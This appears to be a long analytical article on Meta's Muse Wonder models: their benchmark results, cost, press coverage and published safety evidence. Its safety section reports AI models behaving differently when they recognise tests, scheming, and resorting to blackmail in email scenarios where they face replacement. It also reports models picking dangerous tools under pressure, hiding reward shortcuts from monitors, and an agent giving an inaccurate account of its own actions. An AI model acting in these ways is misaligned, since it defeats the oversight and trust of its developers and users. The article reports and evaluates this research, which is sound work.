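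Strict scoring still makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can make a contract useless. A lawyer who plans to review the draft would care more about the share of criteria met. The leading models score similarly on that measure.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each piece of work, and the final score is the average of their pass rates. The 120 tasks therefore produced 240 verdicts. Wonder's score corresponds to 57 passes and Full's to 56, a difference that could be chance, as could Gemini's eight-verdict lead over Wonder. Wonder's lead of almost 15 points over Opus 5.5 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The judges are also unlikely to have favoured Meta, since they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models did badly.

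This is the strongest outside support for any of Meta's agent results, because the tasks are private and every model ran in the same harness. Google's model ranked first, but Meta's table included no Google model. Opus 5.5 and Astra finished behind several small, cheap models, including one that cost nine cents per task. Those small models are unlikely to be better at legal work in general. Some models may be better at following a long list of requirements to the end, either because of their training or because they suit Harvey's harness.

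### Does a larger base model generalise better?

Meta anticipated the suspicion that it had trained for the tests. Its launch post mentions complaints about "benchmaxxing" and its opposite, "big model smell", a compliment for a model that handles unfamiliar tasks better than its scores would suggest. To measure the difference, Meta plotted performance on two groups of tasks.

The horizontal axis shows a composite score on tasks representative of those Meta focused on during post-training, which it calls "in-distribution". The vertical axis shows the average score on tasks it did not target, which it calls "out-of-distribution". Meta plotted two models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, with one point for each model at each level of reasoning effort. As a model thinks for longer, its points move right and up.

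The pattern Meta describes is roughly a pair of parallel lines. For each model,

y = a + b × x,

where x is the score on targeted tasks, y is the score on untargeted tasks, b is how much y rises for each point of x, and a is the height of the line. Meta found that extra reasoning helped the two models similarly on untargeted tasks, so b is about the same for both. But Full's points lie above the trend for Spark 1.3, so its a is higher. Given its score on the tasks Meta trained for, Full does better on other tasks than Spark 1.3's results would predict.

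Meta attributed the shift to the "larger, stronger base models" beneath Wonder and Full. This is a reasonable hypothesis, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, and a larger base model has usually learned more from pretraining that could help with an unfamiliar task. Two models might reach the same score on contract review, one through broad knowledge of how documents work and the other through extensive training on contracts, but only the first would do well at checking an insurance claim.

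However, the plot does not show that size was the cause. Its many points come from only two models, which differ in more than their base. Meta said it had scaled up both pretraining and reinforcement learning for Wonder and had trained on diverse tasks. A wider range of post-training tasks could produce the same shift with no change in the base model. The launch post also does not give the size of either base model, so readers cannot tell how much larger the new one is.

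A shift upwards can also mean that the older model had more narrow practice. Suppose a model's score on targeted tasks is x = g + s, where g reflects general ability and s is the extra score from practising those particular tasks. If performance on untargeted tasks depends on g alone, then

y = a + b × (x − s) = (a − b × s) + b × x.

Practice lowers the line by b × s. If b is 0.6 and Spark 1.3 gained ten more points from practice than Full did, its line would be six points lower than Full's even if the two base models were equally good. This is a realistic possibility because Meta released three updates to Muse Spark in five months, each with more post-training aimed at coding and agent work.

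The comparison is also less reliable if Full's scores on the targeted tasks were mostly higher than any Spark 1.3 reached, because the trend for Spark 1.3 would then be an extrapolation. Scores on the targeted tasks cannot exceed 100%, so as a model approaches that limit, further improvement shows up more on the vertical axis than on the horizontal one. A single curve that bends upwards could then look like two separate lines.

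Meta chose both groups of tasks, and it uses "out-of-distribution" to mean only that it did not target the tasks during post-training. The pretraining data could still have included questions from those tasks, or similar ones, and larger models generally memorise more of their training data. Some of the advantage on these tasks could therefore come from contamination. The choice of untargeted tasks also matters, because almost any two models will differ on some set of tasks.

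Meta could test its explanation more directly. It already trains a series of models of increasing size, so it could give several of them identical post-training and see whether the line rises with model size. It could also hold the base model fixed and vary the range of post-training tasks. The results would be stronger evidence if outsiders chose the untargeted tasks after Meta had finished training.

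Even a successful test of that kind would cover only Meta's own models. Meta introduces the plot by observing that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar work. That difference matters to someone choosing between Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5, but the plot includes no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Full may generalise better than Muse Spark 1.3 but worse than its rivals.

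## What independent tests and the press showed, October to December 2026

Comparing Muse Wonder with its rivals on unfamiliar work requires an outside tester that runs every developer's models in the same way. Artificial Analysis does this for most leading models, and Meta included the firm's Intelligence Index in its launch table. Standard Wonder was six points behind the leader on that index at launch, and 14 points behind on a new version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October.

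### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Version 5 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth a quarter of the total. The weights and task counts in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the best scores from the version 5 announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

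| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private | Best score, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office assignments that end in finished files | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflow tasks in business software | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks that draw on long PDF documents | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
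| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 jobs in a computer's command line | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research tasks in the command line | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics questions | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 questions of fact | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
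| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

A model's total is

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉,

where each s is the score on one test and each w is that test's weight. Ten more points on FrontierCode therefore add 1.5 points to the total, while ten more on GDP.pdf add half a point. AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage. Artificial Analysis compares the models' work in pairs and derives a chess-style rating, much as LMArena does, so it has to put the rating on the same scale as the other scores before averaging.

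Several of the tests are strict. FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition launched the same day, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and it gives zero to any attempt that fails an essential check. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks one of its rules. AA-Omniscience's weight is split between accuracy (10%) and not giving false answers (5%), so a model loses less by answering that it doesn't know than by guessing wrongly.

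Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and the physics questions in its own harness, called Stirrup. This makes the comparison fairer than Meta's SWE-Marathon comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, though a shared harness may still suit some models better than others. Artificial Analysis runs most of the smaller tests three or five times, which reduces the effect of luck in a model's attempts but not in the choice of tasks. One physics question is worth a quarter of a point on the overall index.

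The index also leaves out some of what Meta set out to build. Its tests are mainly English text, while Zuckerberg had called image and video understanding among the most important skills for a personal agent. None of the nine tests measures whether an agent remembers, for example, a user's nut allergy four months later. A low total is good evidence about general ability, but weaker evidence about Meta's narrower claim to lead on personal agents.

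### The scores at launch and on version 5

The day after the launch, Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that only Claude Opus 5.5 had scored higher than Muse Wonder Full. Standard Wonder scored 52 at launch. Its score of 44 on version 5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), a 9 November post about a newer Meta model.

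| Model | At Muse Wonder's launch | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 |

The text of the version 5 announcement doesn't give a total for Full, but it could have scored 50 at most, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. A score of 50 would put Full level with Google's best model and eight points behind Opus 5.5. Standard Wonder was two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which planned to release that model's weights.

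Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't on the same scale. Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 to 37 at max effort because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because the model had become worse. Wonder scored eight points lower on the new version and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both, but that doesn't mean Opus 5.5 performed equally well on both sets of tests.

It is safer to compare models on the same version. Wonder was one point behind Astra at launch and 13 points behind on version 5, so Meta did not lead on either scale.

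Even these gaps need careful interpretation, because version 5 spreads models' scores further apart than version 4.3, the version before it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points more at max effort than at low effort on version 4.3 and 29 points more on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, that difference grew from 10 points to 20.

In the physics test, for example, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. If one model solves seven more questions than another, and all seven remain in the test, its lead grows from 10 percentage points on 70 questions to 17.5 on 40, even though neither model has changed.

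A wider scale could therefore widen Wonder's gap behind Opus 5.5 from six points to between nine and 12, if the spread between models grew as much as the spread between effort levels. The actual gap was 14 points. But the stretching can't have been uniform, since Astra moved closer to Opus 5.5. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with one continuous scale for comparisons over time.

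### Why Wonder fell behind

An obvious explanation for critics of Meta is that the company trained Wonder on public tests, or on tasks very like them, which would make the model do worse once those tests counted for less. Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the weight, now have private questions or answers, and Artificial Analysis says this is the first version in which such tests are the majority.

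A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose Wonder were equally good at everything, and familiarity added c points to its score on each public test. Its total would be a + c × p, where a is its score on private tests and p is the public share of the index. A fall of eight points then requires

c = 8 / (p_old − p_new).

The public share is now 0.4. If it was 0.6 before, familiarity must have added 40 points to every public score. The figure would still be 13 points if the old index had been entirely public, which it was not. Artificial Analysis' comparison page *Muse Glimmer (High) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* lists ten tests that appear to make up the previous version, including AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and AA-Omniscience.

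This somewhat overstates the difficulty. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but was new to the index, so developers may have had less reason to prepare for it. Counting it as unfamiliar lowers the inflation from 40 points to 23, which is still a lot for one cause to produce.

A different mix of tasks could produce the same fall more easily. Artificial Analysis dropped a test of office work, a test of scientific programming and a test of reasoning about long documents. It added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 30% of the new total. If Wonder had averaged 52 on the other 70%, its average x on the two new tests would follow from

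0.7 × 52 + 0.3 × x = 44,

which gives x ≈ 25. Scores in that region are common among models below the top group. Muse Ember, the newer Meta model, scored 27% on FrontierCode. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheap model, 20%. Wonder could have lost its eight points simply by being ordinary at two kinds of work that the old index had not tested.

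The totals can't show which of the two explanations is right. FrontierCode is both new and private, so a poor score there could mean that Wonder had practised for other coding tests, or that it writes code that passes tests but that a maintainer would not want. Artificial Analysis changed the tasks and how secret they were at the same time, so a single total for each model can't separate the two effects. Separate scores for Wonder on public and private tests of the same skill would be far more useful.

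Ember offers a small version of that test. It has the same total as Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36, so the question is where each does better:

| Test | Private | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| GDP.pdf | No | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 27.2% | 34.9% |
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 1521 | 1574 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Yes | 21.1% | 34.7% |

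Meta's model is ahead on both public tests and behind on all three private ones, which is what practice on public tests would produce. The choice of harness doesn't explain the coding result, because Ember also trailed on FrontierCode when it ran in Meta's own coding agent.

Still, the evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The two coding tests have only 66 and 132 tasks, so chance could explain either coding gap. Ember's accuracy on factual questions is low mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Its standout result among the agent tests was on AutomationBench-AA, which is private.

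Wonder also did well on that test, scoring about 68%, level with GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's total was 13 points higher. The test is private, covers professional agent work and penalises agents for breaking rules to finish a job, so it bears directly on Meta's claim. But Ember got the same score at a small fraction of the price, and Gemini 4 Argon was ten points ahead of all three. Wonder's result is good, but it isn't evidence that a model of its size was needed.

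Full's first place on GDP.pdf fits the same pattern. Each task needs an answer based on a long document, and a model passes only if it meets every requirement. The private legal tasks that Vals AI ran used the same all-or-nothing rule, and both Wonder models finished far ahead of Opus 5.5 and Astra on them. Meta's models seem unusually good at following a long list of instructions to the end. However, GDP.pdf is public, and because it has only 100 tasks, Full's score has a margin of error of about nine points. The test contributes less than two points to Full's total.

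The changed tasks and the wider scale probably account for most of Wonder's fall. The Ember results give some reason to suspect that training aimed at public tests also contributed. But the strong results on private office and legal work are evidence against the idea that Meta's models are good only at tests they have seen.

### What each task costs

Artificial Analysis also reports the average cost of completing a task on the index. All of these figures are for version 5.

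| Model and effort | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Wonder at max effort compares badly on score and cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points more for less than a fifth of the cost, and even Astra, which scored 13 points more, was slightly cheaper. Ember compares well, since no cheaper model matched its score.

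Wonder costs about 50 times as much per task as Ember, mostly because Meta charges more per token. Its price is 40 times Ember's for new input and output, and 50 times Ember's for cached input, which makes up most of the bill in agent tests. The two models must therefore use roughly similar amounts of text per task.

Meta had sold the Muse Spark models on price. Muse Spark 1.3 was the cheapest model at its level in September, but Meta gave up that advantage with Wonder six weeks later. The French trade publication LeMagIT noticed immediately. In *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), it wrote that the new models matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on paper, though they did not surpass Opus 5.5, and that their pricing and weak support for businesses held them back.

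A model's cost on an index of coding, physics and office work may not match its cost on other jobs. In Vals AI's legal test, Wonder cost about a third as much per task as Opus 5.5 and passed more than twice as many tasks, so a law firm and a physics department could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it. Full is harder to judge because Meta sells it only by subscription, so its cost per task depends on how much the customer uses it.

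### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with changing tests in another way, with a single scale meant for comparing models over time. Instead of averaging a fixed set of tests, Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

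where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model doesn't need to take every test, because a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. The estimates shift a little as new results come in.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had a score of 166 under the same name, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They ranked Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 and Astra joint first.

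That newsletter came out 11 days after Muse Wonder, and its note on the frontier mentioned models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. This is weak evidence about Wonder, because the note was about Google's progress, and Epoch AI may not yet have had enough results to place a new model. But if Wonder or Full had tied for first, Epoch AI would have had good reason to mention it.

Lee also showed how much the ranking depends on the kind of work. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering benchmarks it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Two leading models can each be ahead on something that matters, which is a reason to judge Meta partly on the work it chose.

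### The lava lamp and other hands-on tests

The most widely discussed test of Wonder in its first week was a single prompt. BridgeMind, a community of software developers, asked standard Wonder to program a 3D lava lamp with transparent glass, moving lava and lighting, and it produced a red cylinder. BridgeMind accused Meta of tuning the model for benchmarks, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, replied "Hmm".

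Wang answered that Meta had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations and that perhaps, in hindsight, it should have. The model card already listed visual and spatial reasoning, especially in 3D, as a weakness. These details come from *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. It also gives a plausible account of why a strong coding model might fail at 3D modeling.

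Much of a coding agent's reinforcement learning depends on feedback that a computer can produce automatically, such as whether a program compiles and passes its tests. But a program that draws a lava lamp can compile and run without an error and still produce a picture that looks completely wrong. One incorrect setting can make the glass solid, and if the lava's shape doesn't change over time, it becomes a still block of colour. However long it thinks, an agent can fix such errors only if it takes a picture of the result, notices what is wrong and works out which lines of code to change.

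This may be what went wrong, but Leiphone points out that only a full record of the model's steps could show it. Wonder may instead have got the geometry wrong or misused the graphics library.

The failed lamp prompt provides almost no evidence of benchmark tuning. If a model tuned too closely to tests failed such a prompt 90% of the time, and an honestly trained model with a known weakness in 3D failed it 80% of the time, one failure would raise the odds of tuning by only an eighth. BridgeMind also tested standard Wonder, while many of Meta's best-known results are for Full.

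The lamp counts more against Meta's claim to Fried that its models did especially well on unfamiliar tasks, since by Wang's account this was one. Meta's evidence was an average over many tasks, and for Full only, so a single failure doesn't refute the claim. But the failure shows why an average isn't enough, because some tasks are more unfamiliar than others. For an agent that has fixed bugs in a thousand codebases, a new codebase and a lava lamp are both unfamiliar, but the lamp is much further from its training.

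Leiphone suggested a better test, with tasks that become less familiar in stages. The model would first fix bugs in an unknown codebase, then build something with a programming interface it had never seen, and finally attempt a visual task with no test script. Testers could also change the agent's tools partway through or give it unfamiliar error messages. If scores fell gradually, the model would be generalising in the ordinary, imperfect way. A sharp drop just outside the trained tasks would support BridgeMind's accusation.

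*花了几百亿美金，但扎克伯格的AI翻身仗栽在一盏灯上* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, took the failure more seriously. Its headline says that Zuckerberg's AI comeback, after tens of billions of dollars, had stumbled over a lamp. The article credited Meta with real strength in coding and legal work and raised the problem of different harnesses on SWE-Marathon, but it argued that a careless mistake can destroy a user's trust in a personal assistant. That is a fair worry about an agent that shops and sends email, although the lamp failure alone gives a shopper very little information.

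The newsletter publisher The Rundown ran a gentler test in its guide, *Muse Wonder* (2026). It gave standard Wonder a brief for a workshop, with an agenda and a budget, and then changed the number of people attending. A final change made the original plan impossible. Wonder correctly explained the conflict and asked which requirements could be relaxed. All three of its answers passed.

This is a useful check on one part of what Meta calls Active Focus, because a badly trained agent might invent a way around the conflict to appear helpful. But the test had only three prompts in one conversation, at high effort and with no tools. The Rundown did not try it on another company's model, and most leading models might well have passed.

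### How the press reported the claim

The main English-language reports came out on 12 and 13 October, two weeks before version 5 of the index. Reporters had Meta's table, the first index scores and what Meta's executives told them. Most were careful to attribute claims to their sources.

*Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (Bell, 2026), in Engadget, attributed the claim to Meta in its headline. Fried's Axios report did so in its opening, which described models that Meta "says can compete at the technological frontier". Axios' headline was less careful, calling them "new frontier-class AI models" without attributing the description to Meta. The report also said Meta's benchmarks showed the models "topping or matching" the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. That was too generous, since standard Wonder trailed Opus 5.5 in nine of the table's 14 rows.

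Android Authority did much the same. The summary at the top of *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) called them Meta's "new frontier AI models", while the article itself attributed that description to Meta. The site had used the Muse agent for a week and found it surprisingly useful, but the agent ran on Muse Spark, so this was not a test of Wonder.

At Fortune, Nusca wrote that Meta "calls" the models frontier models and "says" they can keep up with their rivals. Nusca then used "frontier" in another sense, writing that Wonder is bigger, smarter and slower than Spark and that this is what frontier models are about. By that definition, any large enough model qualifies, whether or not it performs as well as the leaders. Nusca spent more space on whether Meta would earn back its spending.

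The article didn't mention Llama 4, although Fortune (2026) had mentioned it in April in a more cautious report on Muse Spark. Meta had earned some of this trust by publishing results in which it lost. But the October claim was larger than the April one, and there was at least as much reason to check it.

None of these four reports included a test of Wonder. That is understandable on launch day, when reporters have only a few hours and the strongest model requires a subscription. The Stochastic Parrot at least tried to test Wonder, and Chen led with the index score instead of Meta's own benchmarks.

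Meta had said something very similar six weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 2 September that the company thought it had more or less caught up with the biggest laboratories with Muse Spark 1.3. That model was then four or five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The frontier in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

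Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's own comparison. Artificial Analysis had measured 46% for Opus 5.5, the leader in October, so the improvement looks modest, though the two testers may have used different set-ups.

These releases raised the score a model needed to be level with the leaders. One of the three rivals in Meta's launch table was Fable 5.1, which Epoch AI scored at 166 in late October. A Meta model equal to Fable 5.1 would have been eight points behind the leader by mid-November, the same gap by which Epoch AI had said downloadable models lagged the frontier. Wonder could therefore have been close to the frontier on 12 October and fallen behind it five weeks later without getting any worse.

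Meta aimed its new model that month, Muse Ember, at a different part of the market. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own company's coding agent and gave Ember 46 on its Coding Agent Index, against 37 for Haiku 5.5 and 31 for Luna, though Ember had the lowest accuracy on factual questions of the similarly capable models in the comparison. Ember may matter more than Wonder to the cost of running an agent for millions of people, but it is 22 points below Opus 5.5, so Meta's claim to be at the frontier still depends on Wonder and Full.

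## Safety evidence and the debate over slowing development

At launch, Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full safety report soon. In the meantime, it published a model card rating the models under its policy for severe risks.

### Meta's rules for severe risks

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. For each, Meta writes threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training carrying out complex biological work. It then tests a model without safeguards to see how much it would help, and assigns one of three levels.

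| Level | What Meta has concluded about the model | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Nothing further under this policy |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to at least one | Release it only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could already contribute substantially, or releasing it would make a scenario possible that otherwise would not be, and Meta cannot prevent this | Continue development only if the risk is within acceptable levels |

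The company can therefore still release a model rated "high", but it is then relying on its safeguards to make the model safe, so their quality matters much more.

Some of the tests are deliberately sensitive. In cybersecurity, Meta gives the model simple hacking exercises and ten attempts at each. If the model solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and tests it on realistic attacks against whole networks. If all the exercises were equally hard, a model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach that threshold.

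The example Meta gives for safeguards is less demanding. On BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone make biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to get around its safeguards. Meta may set higher thresholds for more capable models, and it monitors use after release.

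Chief AI officer Alexandr Wang and the director of alignment and risk set the level together, and either can approve a release. Wang also leads model development and supervises the director. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release.

The current framework defines critical models more broadly than its predecessor but is vaguer about when Meta would stop development. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a model counted as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The new version also counts a model as critical if developing it further could contribute substantially to one. The old version said Meta would "stop development" of a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. That sentence now refers only to the measures for critical models, which let development continue at "acceptable" levels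 of risk. Elsewhere the new framework says this means moderate or lower, so the practical difference may be small.

### What Meta published about Muse Wonder

Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the new models would reach the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). With safeguards, the model card rates the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta trained the models to refuse to help with harmful acts and to avoid sharing private information without permission. It also recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone.

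Meta described its safeguards more fully for the first Muse Spark, which it had also rated high for chemical and biological risk. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used other systems to detect people who repeatedly tried to misuse it and to monitor for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the protected system refused 98.0% of the BioTIER questions, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. It did less well on a broader test of harmful requests, in which an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Opus 4.6 and 37.6% against GPT-5.4.

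Meta does not appear to have published its promised full report on Muse Wonder by early December, nearly eight weeks after launch. The Muse Spark report is dated 20 days after that model's release. Meta's framework requires a report for each new frontier model "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline.

The delay matters most for cybersecurity. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, could not rule out that the model had reached the high threshold there either, although Meta had rated the first Muse Spark moderate or lower three months earlier. In October, Vals AI ranked Wonder first on its cybersecurity benchmark, as Forlini reported. A model that good at security work can help people defend or attack systems, and outsiders need detailed results to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough.

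Meta has shown that it can publish such results. Its report on the first Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long and includes many tests on which the model did worse than its rivals. For some comparisons, Meta used scores from the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

Rivals disclosed more than Meta did in the month of Muse Wonder's launch. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The evaluation group METR also published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models'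 abilities were limited, and called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Neither disclosure shows that Google's or Anthropic's models are safer than Meta's, but both give outsiders much more to criticise than Meta's 13-page model card for two large models.

### A model that recognised its tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark before its release and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes named Apollo, and cited the safety evaluation as a reason to behave well.

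Such awareness weakens a test because the purpose of the test is to predict how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. Suppose the model recognises a share s of the test cases, and misbehaves at rate b₁ when it does and b₂ when it doesn't. The test measures

measured rate = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂,

but in real use the rate should be closer to b₂. If the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, the result is too favourable.

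Meta looked for this effect by comparing cases in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested with cases in which it didn't. It found a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations. One tested whether the model would invent answers about charts it could not see. The model did so 14% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 32% otherwise. Because it voiced suspicion in only 7% of cases, the effect barely distorted the overall rate of about 31%.

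That calculation counts only the cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. If it had silently recognised half the cases as tests, and had invented answers in 14% of those, its rate of invented answers in real use would be nearly 50%. Nothing shows that this happened, but Meta acknowledged that a model can act on such awareness without mentioning it. The bias could also be smaller than the comparison suggests, because an obvious trick question is easier to recognise as a test and easier to answer well.

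Muse Spark's output raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17.6% of cases on public tests and 1.0% of cases on Meta's unpublished ones. Its training data may have included descriptions of the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic. Either way, keeping test questions private helps with this problem as well as with contamination. Meta found almost no such statements in its tests of dangerous abilities, so Apollo's finding does little to undermine the ratings for chemical and biological risk. The finding matters more for tests of whether the model is honest or accepts human control.

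Apollo also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developer doesn't want. It found limited scheming in realistic settings, but much higher rates when the model had a strong goal and favourable conditions.

Some of Meta's own results were worse. In one benchmark, a model manages a company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it or change its goals. Muse Spark took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about as often, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 never did. The scenarios are unrealistic because they offer the model no ethical way to protect its goal. The benchmark is also public, so GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 may have scored perfectly partly because they recognised it. Meta could not check this because it had no access to their full reasoning.

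Meta said this risk did not yet apply because Muse Spark was not working as an autonomous agent. Five months later, it launched the Muse agent, which runs on a newer version of Muse Spark and has access to users' email. Meta had said it was working to reduce the behaviour before any such use, so the agent's current rate may differ from the April figure, and an updated figure would be useful.

Scale AI, in which Meta owns a 49% stake, also tested Muse Spark. It used PropensityBench, which it had developed with university researchers, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The benchmark offers a model a safe tool and a dangerous one that work equally well, then increases the pressure on it over 12 messages. Muse Spark chose the dangerous tool in 24.5% of the 979 scenarios, most often under time pressure. GPT-5.2 scored 34.3% and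 Gemini 3 Pro 52.9%, but both were older models, so the comparison favors Muse Spark. Muse Spark's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, which suggests that a monitor should check an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives Contemplating mode, which adds reasoning by running several agents in parallel, the same risk levels as standard Muse Spark. The mode was slightly harder to misuse for cyberattacks, but it scored lower on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure (82.5, compared with 89.1 for the standard model).

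All these results concern the first Muse Spark. Muse Wonder has a different base model and further training, so it could do better or worse.

### Complaints about the Muse agent

Three weeks after the Muse agent's launch, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, complained that it had read his private messages without permission. TechRadar repeated the claim as fact in its headline, *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, denied that the agent had read them without Aten's consent.

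The software developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to reproduce the problem on a Mac. Reece's code tried to open Apple's Messages database, but the operating system blocked it because the user had not granted full disk access. When Reece tried to go through another app that had this access, a permission request appeared, which Aten would probably have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly could not read the database without permission, though it was too late to determine what had happened on Aten's computer.

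The agent had made the dispute harder to settle by telling Aten that it had read his notifications, an explanation Reece considered a hallucination. When something goes wrong, users naturally start by asking the agent what it did, but its answer is not reliable evidence. A log that the agent can't alter would be much better.

More complaints came from Meta's own staff in November. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal posts about made-up purchases and chats that seemed meant for other people. One employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Another was asking about the weather for fishing when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts, according to Ma's *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own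 employees* (2026).

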